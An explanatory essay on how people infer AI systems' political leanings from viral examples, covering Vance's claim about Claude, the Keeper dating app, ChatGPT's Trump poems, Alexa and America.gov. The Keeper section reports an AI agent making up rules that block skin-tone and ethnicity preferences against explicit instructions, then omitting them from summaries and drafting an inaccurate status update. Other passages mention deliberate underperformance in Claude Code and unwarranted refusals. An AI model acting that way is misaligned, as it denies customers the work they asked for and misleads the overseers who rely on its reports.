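# How the public infers an AI system's political leanings from isolated examples

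## The inference from one answer to a company's politics

Many people have an opinion about a chatbot's political leanings, but few of them have tested one. They judge from a screenshot, a story they heard or a line in a company's published rules, and they often extend that judgment to the company itself. A *viral example* is a single AI output, incident or rule that people share widely as evidence of a system's politics. Most of the research on such examples and most of the arguments about them come from the United States, and "left" and "right" in this debate have their American meanings.

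On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance gave a speech at Samford University in Birmingham, Alabama, about the state of the country after the Republican Party's midterm losses. He said that, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", the people who create nearly all the powerful AI models are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". Unless the public can hold them to account, he said, "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat" and filter what Americans see. As an example, he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, had recently rewritten somebody's home security system, and that the new version "couldn't report on the race or the gender" of an intruder. These quotations come from Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency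 ANI.

That sentence is nearly all the available evidence for the story. In it, Vance named no homeowner, product or source. According to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which compares coverage of the speech, news outlets passed the claim on "without further detail". The story's origin is unclear. It may have started as a homeowner's social media post, but searches in the days after the speech found no original post, no copy of the code and no reply from Anthropic to Vance, though any of these may exist.

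Without the code, outsiders can't tell what Claude changed. It may have deleted a field from the alert sent to the owner's phone, or added an instruction to whatever program describes the camera images. It may or may not have explained the change. The owner's own request may have accidentally led to it. A homeowner could be annoyed in any of these cases, since the police will want a description of the intruder, but some of them support a political reading much more strongly than others.

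Anthropic had already answered similar complaints. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that several users had accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Most were doing machine learning research, though one ran a dating service and objected that Claude had overridden its users' skin-tone preferences. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, wrote on 27 November that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". That explanation might also fit the homeowner's case, but Arbus wrote four days before Vance spoke and was not responding to Vance.

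### Four steps from one example to an industry

To get from one security system to the politics of an industry, a listener has to accept four things:

1. The event happened as Vance described it.
2. It shows how Claude usually behaves.
3. That behaviour shows what Anthropic intended.
4. What holds for Anthropic holds for the other makers of powerful models.

Any one of these claims can be false while the rest are true. For example, the owner might have asked Claude for a shorter alert and lost the description by accident, and the story might then have been exaggerated in the retelling. Claude might still routinely strip race out of such systems, and Anthropic might want it to. Refuting the example therefore removes one reason to believe the conclusion but does little to show that the conclusion is false, which is easy to forget when a screenshot turns out to be fake.

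Even if the story is accurate in every detail, it may describe the only time Claude did this. Claude edits a lot of code for many people, and one odd edit is consistent with almost any rate of such edits. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to give Claude the same job many times, with different owners, cameras and wordings, and count how often the description disappeared. Vance gave no such count. A single case does show that the behaviour is possible, and one occurrence may be enough to matter to the owner of that house.

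An AI system can also behave in a certain way regularly without anyone having planned it. Claude might leave race and gender out of alerts because it has learned a general caution about personal data and applies it where it makes no sense. But companies sometimes deliberately build in limits that users cannot see. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that quietly lowered the quality of its help with some kinds of AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company retreated after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The limits had nothing to do with left or right, but outsiders could be sure they were intentional. Anthropic's own documentation for the model, which Pearl quotes, stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", which is much stronger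 evidence of intent than a collection of strange outputs would have been.

By making an exception for Musk, Vance already concedes that AI companies differ. Each company trains its own models and writes its own rules, so Anthropic could have planned the change to the alarm while its rivals planned nothing like it. The pattern could also extend across the industry without any company intending it, if several companies train on much the same text and their models pick up the same habit.

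Small doubts add up along such a chain. A listener who gives each step an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The conclusion might still be true on other grounds, and Vance offered one, the politics of the people who build the models. That is a separate argument that doesn't depend on the homeowner story, but it requires evidence that the builders' opinions affect the answers. Vance introduced the story as "just an example", and an illustration does not have to prove the claim it illustrates, but the claim then needs other evidence.

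### How a chatbot produces an answer

Inside a chatbot is a language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. At each point the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far: the company's instructions, the user's message and whatever part of the answer already exists. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of all these draws:

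P(answer) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × p(token n | prompt, tokens 1 to n − 1)

The same question can get different answers because the software picks words at random, weighted by probability. Suppose a user asks whether a tax cut worked, and the model has a 60% chance of opening with "Supporters" and a 40% chance of opening with "Critics" (invented numbers). About four in ten users will get an answer that starts with the critics, and the rest of that answer may well lean on the critics' case, since each word depends on the ones before it. Two people can therefore post genuine screenshots that suggest opposite political leanings.

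A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the odds in the example stay at 60 to 40. At 0.5 they become about 69 to 31, and as the temperature falls towards zero, the model opens with "Supporters" almost every time. Even then, the probabilities and the answer can change with small changes in the user's wording, an earlier message in the conversation, a web page that the chatbot has looked up, or an update to the model.

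Long tasks leave more room for this variation than short questions do. A model that rewrites a program makes dozens of choices, and each one becomes part of the text that shapes the next. *AI #160*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, mentions a case in which 150 separate copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, analysed the same economics data and produced widely varying results. MIT LIDS's *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* describes a study of older models in which researchers showed GPT-4, Gemini and Claude real videos from Neighbors, a platform where residents share camera footage. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether it would recommend calling the police, and the models' decisions were inconsistent. This variation doesn't excuse the edit that Vance described, if it happened, but a second homeowner with the same request might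 have received a different program.

An AI system samples its answer at random from possible answers with different probabilities. Those probabilities have several sources, and a company has more control over some than others.

The earliest source is the *training data*, a vast collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Training adjusts the model to predict each next token in that text, and in the process the model learns facts, habits of phrasing and opinions, including the opinions of whoever writes most. A company decides which collections to use and what to filter out, but nobody reads all of the text, so a political tendency that comes from it may surprise the people who built the model.

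A company's wishes enter more directly in *post-training*, the later stage of training in which it shapes how a model behaves towards users, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer it prefers. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character", and that the company chose this approach over hard-coding a list of rules. A critic looking for Anthropic's politics could reasonably start with that document. But telling a model to use good judgment cannot settle every case in advance, and a model that has to work out what good character requires of a burglar alarm may arrive at a rule that nobody at the company wrote or wanted.

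A company can also steer a finished model with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions it gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and phone apps use one to supply the current date and to encourage certain habits, such as a standard format for code. Updates to those prompts do not apply to the API, the connection through which other firms build Claude into their own products. The same model may therefore have different instructions in Anthropic's app and in a security company's software, and a screenshot rarely shows which instructions it had. If the homeowner in Vance's story was using another firm's product, that firm's system prompt could have caused the change.

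Finally, *personalisation* changes a chatbot's answers based on what it remembers or guesses about the user. Someone who has spent months asking for help with a union campaign may get a different answer about the minimum wage than a new user would. The person who shares the answer may not know that their chat history affected it, and the people who see it online can't check.

### Slant, leaning, perceived slant and intent

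People arguing about viral examples often confuse four different things. One is *slant*, the degree to which a particular answer favours one political side. In an invented example, Maya asks a chatbot whether her city should ban gas stoves in new buildings, and it gives four arguments for the ban and one against. This answer slants left, because in American politics support for the ban comes mostly from the left.

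Maya supports the ban and thinks the answer is fair. She shows the same text to her neighbour Tom, who cooks with gas and calls it propaganda. Both are reporting *perceived slant*, the slant that human readers see in an answer, whatever its cause or accuracy.

A local newspaper then asks the chatbot 1,000 political questions. Of the answers, 510 favour the left and 490 favour the right, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The chatbot shows no clear *leaning*, which is a system's tendency to favour one political side over many answers. The stove answer was still slanted. If the count had been 800 to 200, the chatbot would have had a strong leaning to the left and Tom would have been right about the system, but he could not have known this from one answer.

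*Intent* is what the company meant the system to do. In this case, its engineers had told the model to follow public health agencies on questions about air quality, and nobody had thought about stoves. They intended accuracy about pollution, and the slant was a side effect. If they had instead told the model to build support for the ban, the same answer would have been deliberate persuasion. Maya and Tom could not tell from the answer alone which instruction the engineers had given.

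Unlike Maya's example, Vance's requires people to agree that it has a slant before they can infer anything about Claude's leaning from it. A change to a security system is an action and contains no political argument whose two sides a reader could weigh. Whether it seems slanted depends partly on who is looking. One person may see the removal of race and gender from an alert as progressive squeamishness about naming an intruder's race, another as a privacy measure, and a third as a bug.

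### What the two sides say about viral examples

People who take such examples seriously believe they expose a lean that companies hide. Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026), written after Vance's speech, describes bias in AI as a more "insidious and subtle" threat than the loss of human control that others worry about. It quotes Larry Ward, who runs the technology firm Market Rithm. Ward told KTRH, a Houston station, that AI "came to life during peak woke" and took its directives from that moment. He said the people who programmed it are "woke as heck" and that users who come to rely on it will get answers about politics and policy rooted in that ideology, much as he thinks they already do from the mainstream media. He believes companies could correct this by drawing on a wider range of sources and viewpoints, but doubts whether they have the will. To someone who shares this view, the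 story about the alarm is a rare look at that lean, because no company will advertise it and most users can't run a large test.

Ward's argument has some merit. The hidden limits of June 2026 show that a company can make its model worse at a task without telling the user at that moment. Training also gives a company power over the tone of millions of conversations, and people who did not choose the model's values can reasonably ask about them. But Ward argues from the date when the systems appeared and from their makers' politics, and neither can distinguish a deliberate edit from a mistake. Treating every odd output as evidence of a hidden lean would also make the claim impossible to disprove.

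The opposing view is that people pick viral examples to support a conclusion they already hold. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, treats Vance's speech as the latest round of an old complaint about liberal bias, and calls the complaint a con. Molloy's main evidence is that Vance warns that the builders of AI will push their politics into every answer, then exempts "the one guy who's been caught doing it", Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok. On this account, Vance started with the conclusion, looked for a story to fit it, and passed over any story that contradicted it.

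Anyone who objects in principle to builders putting their politics into a product has no reason to excuse one of them, so criticizing the exception is fair. But saying Musk was "caught" is a claim about intent, and the case against him has to establish the same things as the case against Anthropic: what Grok produced, how often, on whose instructions, and whether this is evidence about other companies. An example chosen for partisan reasons can still be true and typical.

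The two views conflict less than their holders think. Chatbots might lean to the left even if the examples in circulation are badly chosen, or they might have no leaning and still produce, by chance and error, many answers that infuriate one side. Both cases would produce a steady supply of screenshots, so collecting more of them cannot show which is true.

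## How a single example is found, shared and reported

Most screenshots of chatbot answers reach only a few people. The famous ones have tended to spread in much the same way. A user posts an answer on a social network, commentators with large followings repost it and add a conclusion, partisan outlets write articles about the reposts, and politicians cite the answer. Along the way, people drop details that a reader would need to judge the example.

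Much of the context is lost when someone first shares an example. A screenshot usually shows one question and one answer, leaving out the system prompt, anything the user typed earlier, anything the chatbot had stored about the user, and any failed attempts. Someone who asked the same question six times and posted the sixth answer has little reason to mention the first five, and may not think of this as hiding anything. Other users can partly check the example by trying the question themselves, but those who get a dull answer have no reason to post it, so readers of a thread full of successful repeats can't know how many people tried and failed.

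Reporters often express some doubt in the body of an article, but the headline, which is all that many people see, has little room for it. A politician's retelling may be even shorter. The public heard the story about the home security system this way, from Vance. If the company fixes the problem, it does so after people have shared the screenshot, which still shows the old answer.

### The Keeper case

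The dating-service complaint that Pearl reported came from Jake Kozloski, the founder and chief executive of Keeper, which uses AI to match its members. He said in posts on X on 27 and 28 November 2026 that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had intentionally sabotaged a separate model that estimates IQ. According to *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026), Keeper audited its code with Gemini 4 Neon, a rival model from Google, and found rules that treated skin tone as a protected field.

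Kozloski shared a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of a program. In it, a member marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important", and the system threw out the whole entry, so the member lost the preference about eyes as well. Keeper's evaluation found that this had happened to roughly 6.5% of the members who wrote preferences about looks. Without knowing how many members wrote such preferences, outsiders can't tell whether the rule affected dozens of people or thousands.

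He also published a timeline, with excerpts from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the history of proposed code changes. On 15 October, a Keeper engineer told Claude to test every stated preference about looks, including skin tone. On 20 October, the company's machine-learning lead asked for both members' ethnicities to go into the attraction model and said that each feature should stay unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed. An hour later, a sub-agent, a helper program handling part of Claude's job, labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked its use unless Keeper's leaders approved. About half an hour later, a second sub-agent, assigned to criticise the work, extended the block to skin tone.

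According to the timeline, Claude wrote in a log on 22 October that the restriction would stand unless the machine-learning lead objected. It then cut the mention of skin tone from a shortened Slack update for the leaders. Later that day it told an engineer that skin-tone preferences should stay, while another sub-agent was removing them and calling the removal a correction. On 19 November it drafted an update for the leaders confirming that all stated preferences worked.

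The timeline only partly supports the word "silently". Claude put the restriction in writing and gave the machine-learning lead a chance to object, and for about five weeks nobody at Keeper stopped it. A careful reader of the logs could have noticed the restriction in October. But the summaries that busy managers were most likely to read left it out, and according to Kozloski, the November summary was wrong.

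Kozloski blamed Anthropic for "silently imposing your ideology on paying customers' products". His own evidence makes a direct order from the company look unlikely, because the rule appeared midway through the job, an hour after Claude had agreed to the opposite. A general wariness about race, learned in post-training, would fit the logs better. In that case, Anthropic would be partly responsible for the result, but this wouldn't show that anyone there wanted it.

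Anthropic's explanation was more tentative than the versions of it that spread. As Pearl quotes him, Arbus flatly denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work, but he qualified the "overcaution" explanation with "As far as we can tell" and applied it only to "some reports". He added that users could ask Claude to review and remove the rules it had made for itself, and that the company was working on the problem for future models. Two days later, Mark (2026) published *Claude secretly rewrites dating app code* on Investment Watch Blog. Its headline included "Anthropic calls it 'overcaution'" but omitted both qualifications. The headline also presented the secret rewriting as fact, although the text attributes the claim to Kozloski. The post opens with an expletive and a link to a post by Polymarket, a betting market, so its readers were several steps away from the logs.

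Arbus complained that people were also sharing screenshots of an outdated system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's behaviour and safeguards. The screenshots came from the June dispute over hidden limits in Claude Fable 5. Those limits were deliberate, so anyone who saw the screenshots next to Kozloski's claim could easily have concluded that Anthropic had admitted to something it actually denied.

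Two outlets framed the claim differently. Pearl, writing for the technology site Gizmodo, placed it among complaints from machine-learning researchers, some of whom suspected Anthropic of hobbling potential competitors. Pearl qualified the account of the logs with "assuming Kozloski's description is accurate" and quoted an X user who mocked Keeper as "a race and iq based dating app". The conservative site RedState published its article on the evening of 27 November. *'Sabotage': Matchmaker Runs People's Love Interests Through Claude AI* (Becker, 2026) calls the results "alarming" later in its headline, describes Claude as "secretly altering love preferences" in its summary, and includes "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" among its topic labels. A Gizmodo reader could come away thinking about how Anthropic treats its customers or about a dubious dating app, while RedState's labels tied the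 event to a running argument about progressive policies on race.

Faisal also mentions an outside test of 189 Claude Code sessions, in which the model wrote worse code when it was told that its work would train another model without human review. That result is relevant to the researchers' complaint but has little to do with skin tone. For Keeper, the public evidence at the end of November still consisted of excerpts that Kozloski had chosen. He had offered to show the material to independent researchers in a live screenshare, and he was still assembling his evidence about the IQ model. He had already published far more than most people who post a viral example.

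### ChatGPT's poems about Trump and Biden

Anyone with an account on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could repeat the best-known early example, so checking it didn't require logs. According to Fox News, a Twitter user called Echo Chamber asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring Donald Trump. ChatGPT declined on the grounds that it could not have opinions or feelings about a specific person, then wrote a glowing poem about President Biden. The fact-checking site Snopes confirmed the difference in the headline of an article published on 31 January 2023.

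Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reports that a tweet making the same comparison then drew 29 million views. Elon Musk replied that it was "a serious concern". Fox host Laura Ingraham also showed the two results on television and warned that people were turning the chatbot into "simply another tool of the Left", according to The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias*.

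Reporters who tried the prompts got much the same result. In Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, the chatbot again refused to admire Trump, this time offering a poem that "objectively describes" his impact, and praised Biden as "a leader with a heart of gold". *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) quotes another refusal, in which ChatGPT said it was not programmed to produce "partisan, biased or political" content, and another Biden poem, about "a leader with a heart so true". The difference in how ChatGPT treated the two men persisted across users even though the wording changed, which is hard to explain as a single chance response. A reporter for The College Fix, a conservative site about universities, found a similar gap on gun control, with ChatGPT writing a poem for it but refusing to write one against it.

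The cause of the difference is less clear. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The College Fix that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained it to hew to left-wing ideology". People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule or trained the model specifically to avoid Trump, and that its researchers were puzzled. One possible explanation was that the human graders who rated ChatGPT's answers had marked down inflammatory ones. Because so much online writing about Trump is hostile, the model may have learned to associate his name with inflammatory text. This explanation was a guess, and the people who denied the rule had an interest in denying it. Their denial also covered only measures aimed at Trump, so the graders' own politics may still have shaped the model more generally.

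On 16 February OpenAI replied in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), acknowledging that users had shared outputs "that they consider politically biased, offensive, or otherwise objectionable". The Washington Times (2023) reported that the people behind ChatGPT had acknowledged that it "sometimes delivers" such results, omitting the words "they consider". Its account was still close to what OpenAI admitted elsewhere in the post. Bass (2023) reported that the company wrote that ChatGPT sometimes "refuses outputs that it shouldn't".

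The refusals continued after OpenAI's reply. *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that ChatGPT still would not write a poem about Trump in mid-April but wrote one in early May. One poem doesn't prove that OpenAI had fixed the problem, since the same prompt can produce different answers. The commentary mentions the change in a single sentence, and few of the people who saw the tweet in February are likely to have read it.

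### Alexa on Harris and Trump

On 3 September 2024, a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa answered that it could not promote a party or candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, it called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and gave reasons to support her. The video was viewed millions of times, and other owners got the same results from their own devices. *Yes, Amazon Alexa gave reasons to vote for Harris but not Trump*, a fact check by the local television station KENS 5, confirmed the difference.

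The claim grew stronger as it reached politicians. Trump's spokesman, Steven Cheung, called it "BIG TECH ELECTION INTERFERENCE!" Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon's chief executive the day after the video appeared. Graham (2024) was fairly careful, calling the exchange "reported" and describing it as "exhibit A" of liberal bias "in many conservatives' minds". The headline on the Senate Judiciary Committee website was blunter, stating that Alexa's "political bias is election interference".

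Two news reports later explained most of what had happened. The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) used internal Amazon documents to trace the Harris answers to Info LLM, a language model that Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, citing a person familiar with a briefing that Amazon gave to House Judiciary Committee staff, reported that Amazon employees had written fixed replies that blocked requests for reasons to vote for Trump or Biden. They had not written one for Harris because so few people were asking about her. Between 21 July, when she entered the race, and 2 September, Alexa received 14,000 requests for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 for reasons to vote for Harris.

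According to the two reports, the list that triggered the fixed reply covered Trump but not Harris, so a question about Harris went to software designed to give a helpful answer. The Fox account depends on one unnamed source relaying what Amazon said in its own defence, and the Post noted that its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon. But internal messages seen by the Post show engineers rushing to find out what had gone wrong, which would be strange if their colleagues had planned it. The omission still favoured one candidate two months before an election, and Amazon apologised for it at the briefing.

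Trump's side did not accept the word "error". Jason Miller, a senior adviser, compared the incident to technology companies' handling of the Hunter Biden laptop story, according to The Post Millennial. A writer for the technology site BGR joked about bugs that "always seem to point in the same ideological direction". But Alexa had earlier made an error in Trump's favour. The Washington Post reported in October 2023 that the assistant repeatedly called the 2020 election "stolen".

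A single recording also did not show how much the Harris answers varied. Before the fix, Alexa gave reporters at Fox News Digital one answer that recommended "a female of color" with a plan to address racial injustice, and another that promised "a tough-on-crime approach". Both favoured Harris, but a person who heard only the second would have formed a different idea of Alexa's supposed politics from someone who heard only the first.

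Amazon blocked the Harris answers within two hours of the video's appearance. The explanation spread more widely than such explanations often do, since a Fox outlet reported in a headline that the responses "weren't pre-programmed". Cheung reasonably asked whether Amazon would have caught the error if nobody had pointed it out on social media. According to the briefing, the company learned of the error from the viral video, so the video was useful as a bug report even though it was poor evidence of Amazon's intentions.

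### America.gov, mocked from the left

Trump launched America.gov, a federal website with an AI chatbot, on 29 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, the White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok to answer questions using information from about 29,000 government websites.

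Within hours, Trump's critics were posting the chatbot's answers that contradicted him. The left-leaning media company MeidasTouch shared a screenshot in which the chatbot stated that "former President Donald J. Trump has been criminally indicted". Keith Edwards, a political strategist, wrote "America.gov is woke". Raw Story built an article from posts like these, *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted the chatbot's statement that Biden had won in 2020 and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

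The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), reported that the site began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Critics had enjoyed the chatbot's first answers because they went against the wishes of the administration that built it, and many took the refusals as proof that the administration had stepped in.

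The chatbot switched between answering and refusing questions several times over two days. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that it answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused it in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that at about 9:15 on Wednesday morning it would not tell an Axios reporter who had won in 2020, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, said that it refused a question about inflation on Wednesday, while the news agency AFP reported that it answered one the same day. When Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was giving its original answers again.

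Lotz asked specialists what could explain this. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that questions about the election might be borderline, so that chance determined whether the model treated each one as too political. Gemini and Grok might also handle such questions differently, and the site may store answers for up to two hours and reuse them. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause but said that guardrails might also be steering the answers towards what the president or his party wants. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated".

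### Six reports on the same chatbot

Coverage of America.gov shows how much a reader's impression could depend on the outlet. Raw Story and Legum's newsletter, Popular Information, were critical of Trump throughout. AP and AFP are wire services whose stories other outlets reprint.

| Report | Wording of the headline or subtitle | Cause given for the refusals | Reports that answers came back? |
|---|---|---|---|
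| ABC News (AP), 29 September | Answers "undercut many statements" | None | No |
| Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) | "Reprogrammed" | The administration "appears to have changed" it | No |
| Legum, 30 September | "Censored" | The administration | Yes |
| Stan, 30 September | "Dodged politics" | None | No |
| Lotz, 30 September | "You might not get an answer" | Several possible, none established | Yes |
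| The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) (AFP) | "Pulls back" | Unclear | No |

Raw Story credited the word "reprogrammed" to a "fact checker", meaning Dale. Dale had written that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, and the first sentence of Raw Story's article keeps that doubt. Legum's subtitle called the chatbot "censored", although the same article reported that it was answering again within hours. A brief order from the White House, stored answers or chance could each explain that.

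The return of the answers received the least attention. AP's story came out too early to include it. The Straits Times published AFP's story more than four hours after Lotz had reported that the answers were back, but the story still gave readers the impression that the chatbot had stopped answering questions about the election. Six articles about one launch can't establish how the left-leaning press or the wire services usually cover chatbots, and none of the six comes from a conservative outlet.

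Conservative coverage of other incidents contains similar shifts. In the autumn of 2026, the public broadcaster NPR investigated a network of websites, run by unidentified people, that posed as local newspapers and promoted mostly Democrats. ChatGPT had cited some of them. One, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about a single Democratic candidate for Congress. *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* (Smith, 2026), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, summarised these findings accurately in its text. Its headline, however, made ChatGPT the culprit, though the people running the sites might just as well have been targeting the chatbot.

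An outlet can also pair an example with a larger study, making each seem to confirm the other. In *The AI you use every day is biased*, an article for Fox News, Macias (2026) recalls a prompt that asked Gemini to judge all 100 US senators against Google's rules on hate speech. Gemini named several Republicans and no Democrats. "That episode is not an isolated case", Macias writes, citing a report by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, which found that most AI systems lean left. The report may be right about the systems, but Macias does not mention anyone repeating or rewording the senators prompt, or checking the names Gemini gave, so the example is still only one answer.

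## Whether one answer shows how a system usually answers

A single genuine answer can refute the claim that a system never does something. If a company promises that its chatbot won't recommend candidates, one recommendation breaks the promise, however many neutral answers the chatbot also gave. But that one answer can't show that the chatbot usually recommends candidates, does so more than its rivals, or favours one party on average. Checking those claims requires counting the answers that people didn't post as well as the ones they did.

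A screenshot of one answer can be evidence of a political leaning, but it doesn't prove one. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how many attempts it took to get the answer.

### The attempts behind a screenshot

Suppose a chatbot must be one of two kinds, with these invented rates. A leaning chatbot gives a *one-sided answer*, containing only the left's arguments, to one political question in 100. A fair chatbot does so by accident, once in 100,000 questions. If someone asks one question, a leaning chatbot is therefore 1,000 times as likely as a fair one to give a one-sided answer. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio of 1,000 is very strong evidence.

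If people keep asking until they get a one-sided answer, the ratio becomes:

likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − p1)^k] / [1 − (1 − p0)^k]

Here p1 is the chance that the leaning chatbot gives a one-sided answer to any one question, p0 is the same chance for the fair chatbot, and k is the number of attempts. The leaning chatbot has a 1 − p1 chance of giving some other kind of answer, and a (1 − p1)^k chance of doing so k times in a row. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one answer is one-sided, and one is enough for a screenshot. The denominator is the same calculation for the fair chatbot.

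The last column of this table gives the belief that a reader should end up with after starting out undecided, at 50%.

| Attempts (k) | Chance that a leaning chatbot supplies a screenshot | Chance that a fair chatbot supplies one | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the chatbot leans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1% | About 100 | 99% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 9.5% | About 10 | 91% |
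| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | About 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | About 1 | 50% |

After 1,000 attempts, the screenshot is still good evidence of bias, because a fair chatbot would probably not have given such an answer even once. After a million, a fair chatbot and a biased one would both almost certainly have done so, so the screenshot can't help anyone tell them apart. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of attempts, which a screenshot almost never shows.

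The number of attempts behind an answer, k, includes other people's attempts. If a million users each ask a chatbot one political question and a social network spreads the strangest answer, the person who posted it can honestly say that it came up on the first try. For that person k is 1, but for everyone who saw the answer only because it was the strangest, k is a million. The person who posted it may therefore have good reason to be suspicious of the chatbot, while strangers have almost none.

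The evidence weakens after far fewer attempts if fair chatbots give one-sided answers more often. Suppose a leaning chatbot gives one-sided answers half the time and a fair one does so one time in 20. A single attempt gives a ratio of 10 and ten attempts give about 2.5. After 50 attempts, which one user could make in an afternoon, the ratio is close to 1.

Real rates are hard to find. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated from a sample of real traffic that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. A rate just below that would still produce nearly 100 biased answers in every million. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, replied that multiple studies of the same model still showed a political bias problem. Both could be right, because OpenAI's percentage covers all of ChatGPT's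 answers, including those about recipes and homework. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics (another invented figure), 0.01% of all answers could be as many as one in ten of the political ones. OpenAI also graded the answers with its own model and left out those that relied on web search.

The wording of a question also changes the rate. In a separate test of about 500 questions, OpenAI found little or no bias when the question was neutral or slightly slanted, and moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. Strongly charged liberal questions made the answers least objective. One asked why "we" were funding "racist border militarization" while children died seeking asylum. Someone who wants a striking screenshot will soon learn to ask questions like that, so a screenshot that leaves out the question is much weaker evidence.

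The form of a question can greatly change how a chatbot responds. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a 2023 article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, tested ChatGPT on 62 political statements. When asked directly for its opinion, GPT-4, the better of the two models then available, gave a straight answer on only five. When made to pick from a list of options, it gave an opinion about 80% of the time. The article concludes that chatbots are so sensitive to the prompt that "people can find evidence for whatever they want to believe".

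### When only one side's finds circulate

Selection can also lead readers to the wrong conclusion. A chatbot with no overall leaning might produce, in every million answers, ten that are slanted to the left and ten that are slanted to the right. If conservative users look for the left-slanted answers and post all ten, and nobody looks for the right-slanted ones, a reader of those posts sees ten examples of left-wing slant and no examples of right-wing slant. The reader would see the same thing if the chatbot leaned strongly to the left.

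The mix of examples in circulation depends on how often the chatbot slants each way, multiplied by how likely people are to find and share each kind of answer. Suppose a chatbot slants right twice as often as it slants left, but users are ten times as likely to share a left-slanted answer. Readers will see five left-slanted examples for every right-slanted one and will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the chatbot leans left, even if every screenshot is genuine.

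Left-wing users can do the same in their own online communities. Each group then has a collection of real answers that seem to prove opposite things about the same chatbot, and each may think the other's collection is mostly fake. A reader who follows only one group cannot estimate how likely people are to share each kind of answer. Looking at both collections helps, but only if the two groups searched about equally hard.

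### Different answers for different users

In the calculations so far, every attempt counts as the same experiment. But because systems personalise their answers, an answer that is typical for one person may be rare for another.

In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, a Princeton University team measured this in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The users installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT each political question four times, twice with its memory of the user on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican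 side) without being told which answers had used memory.

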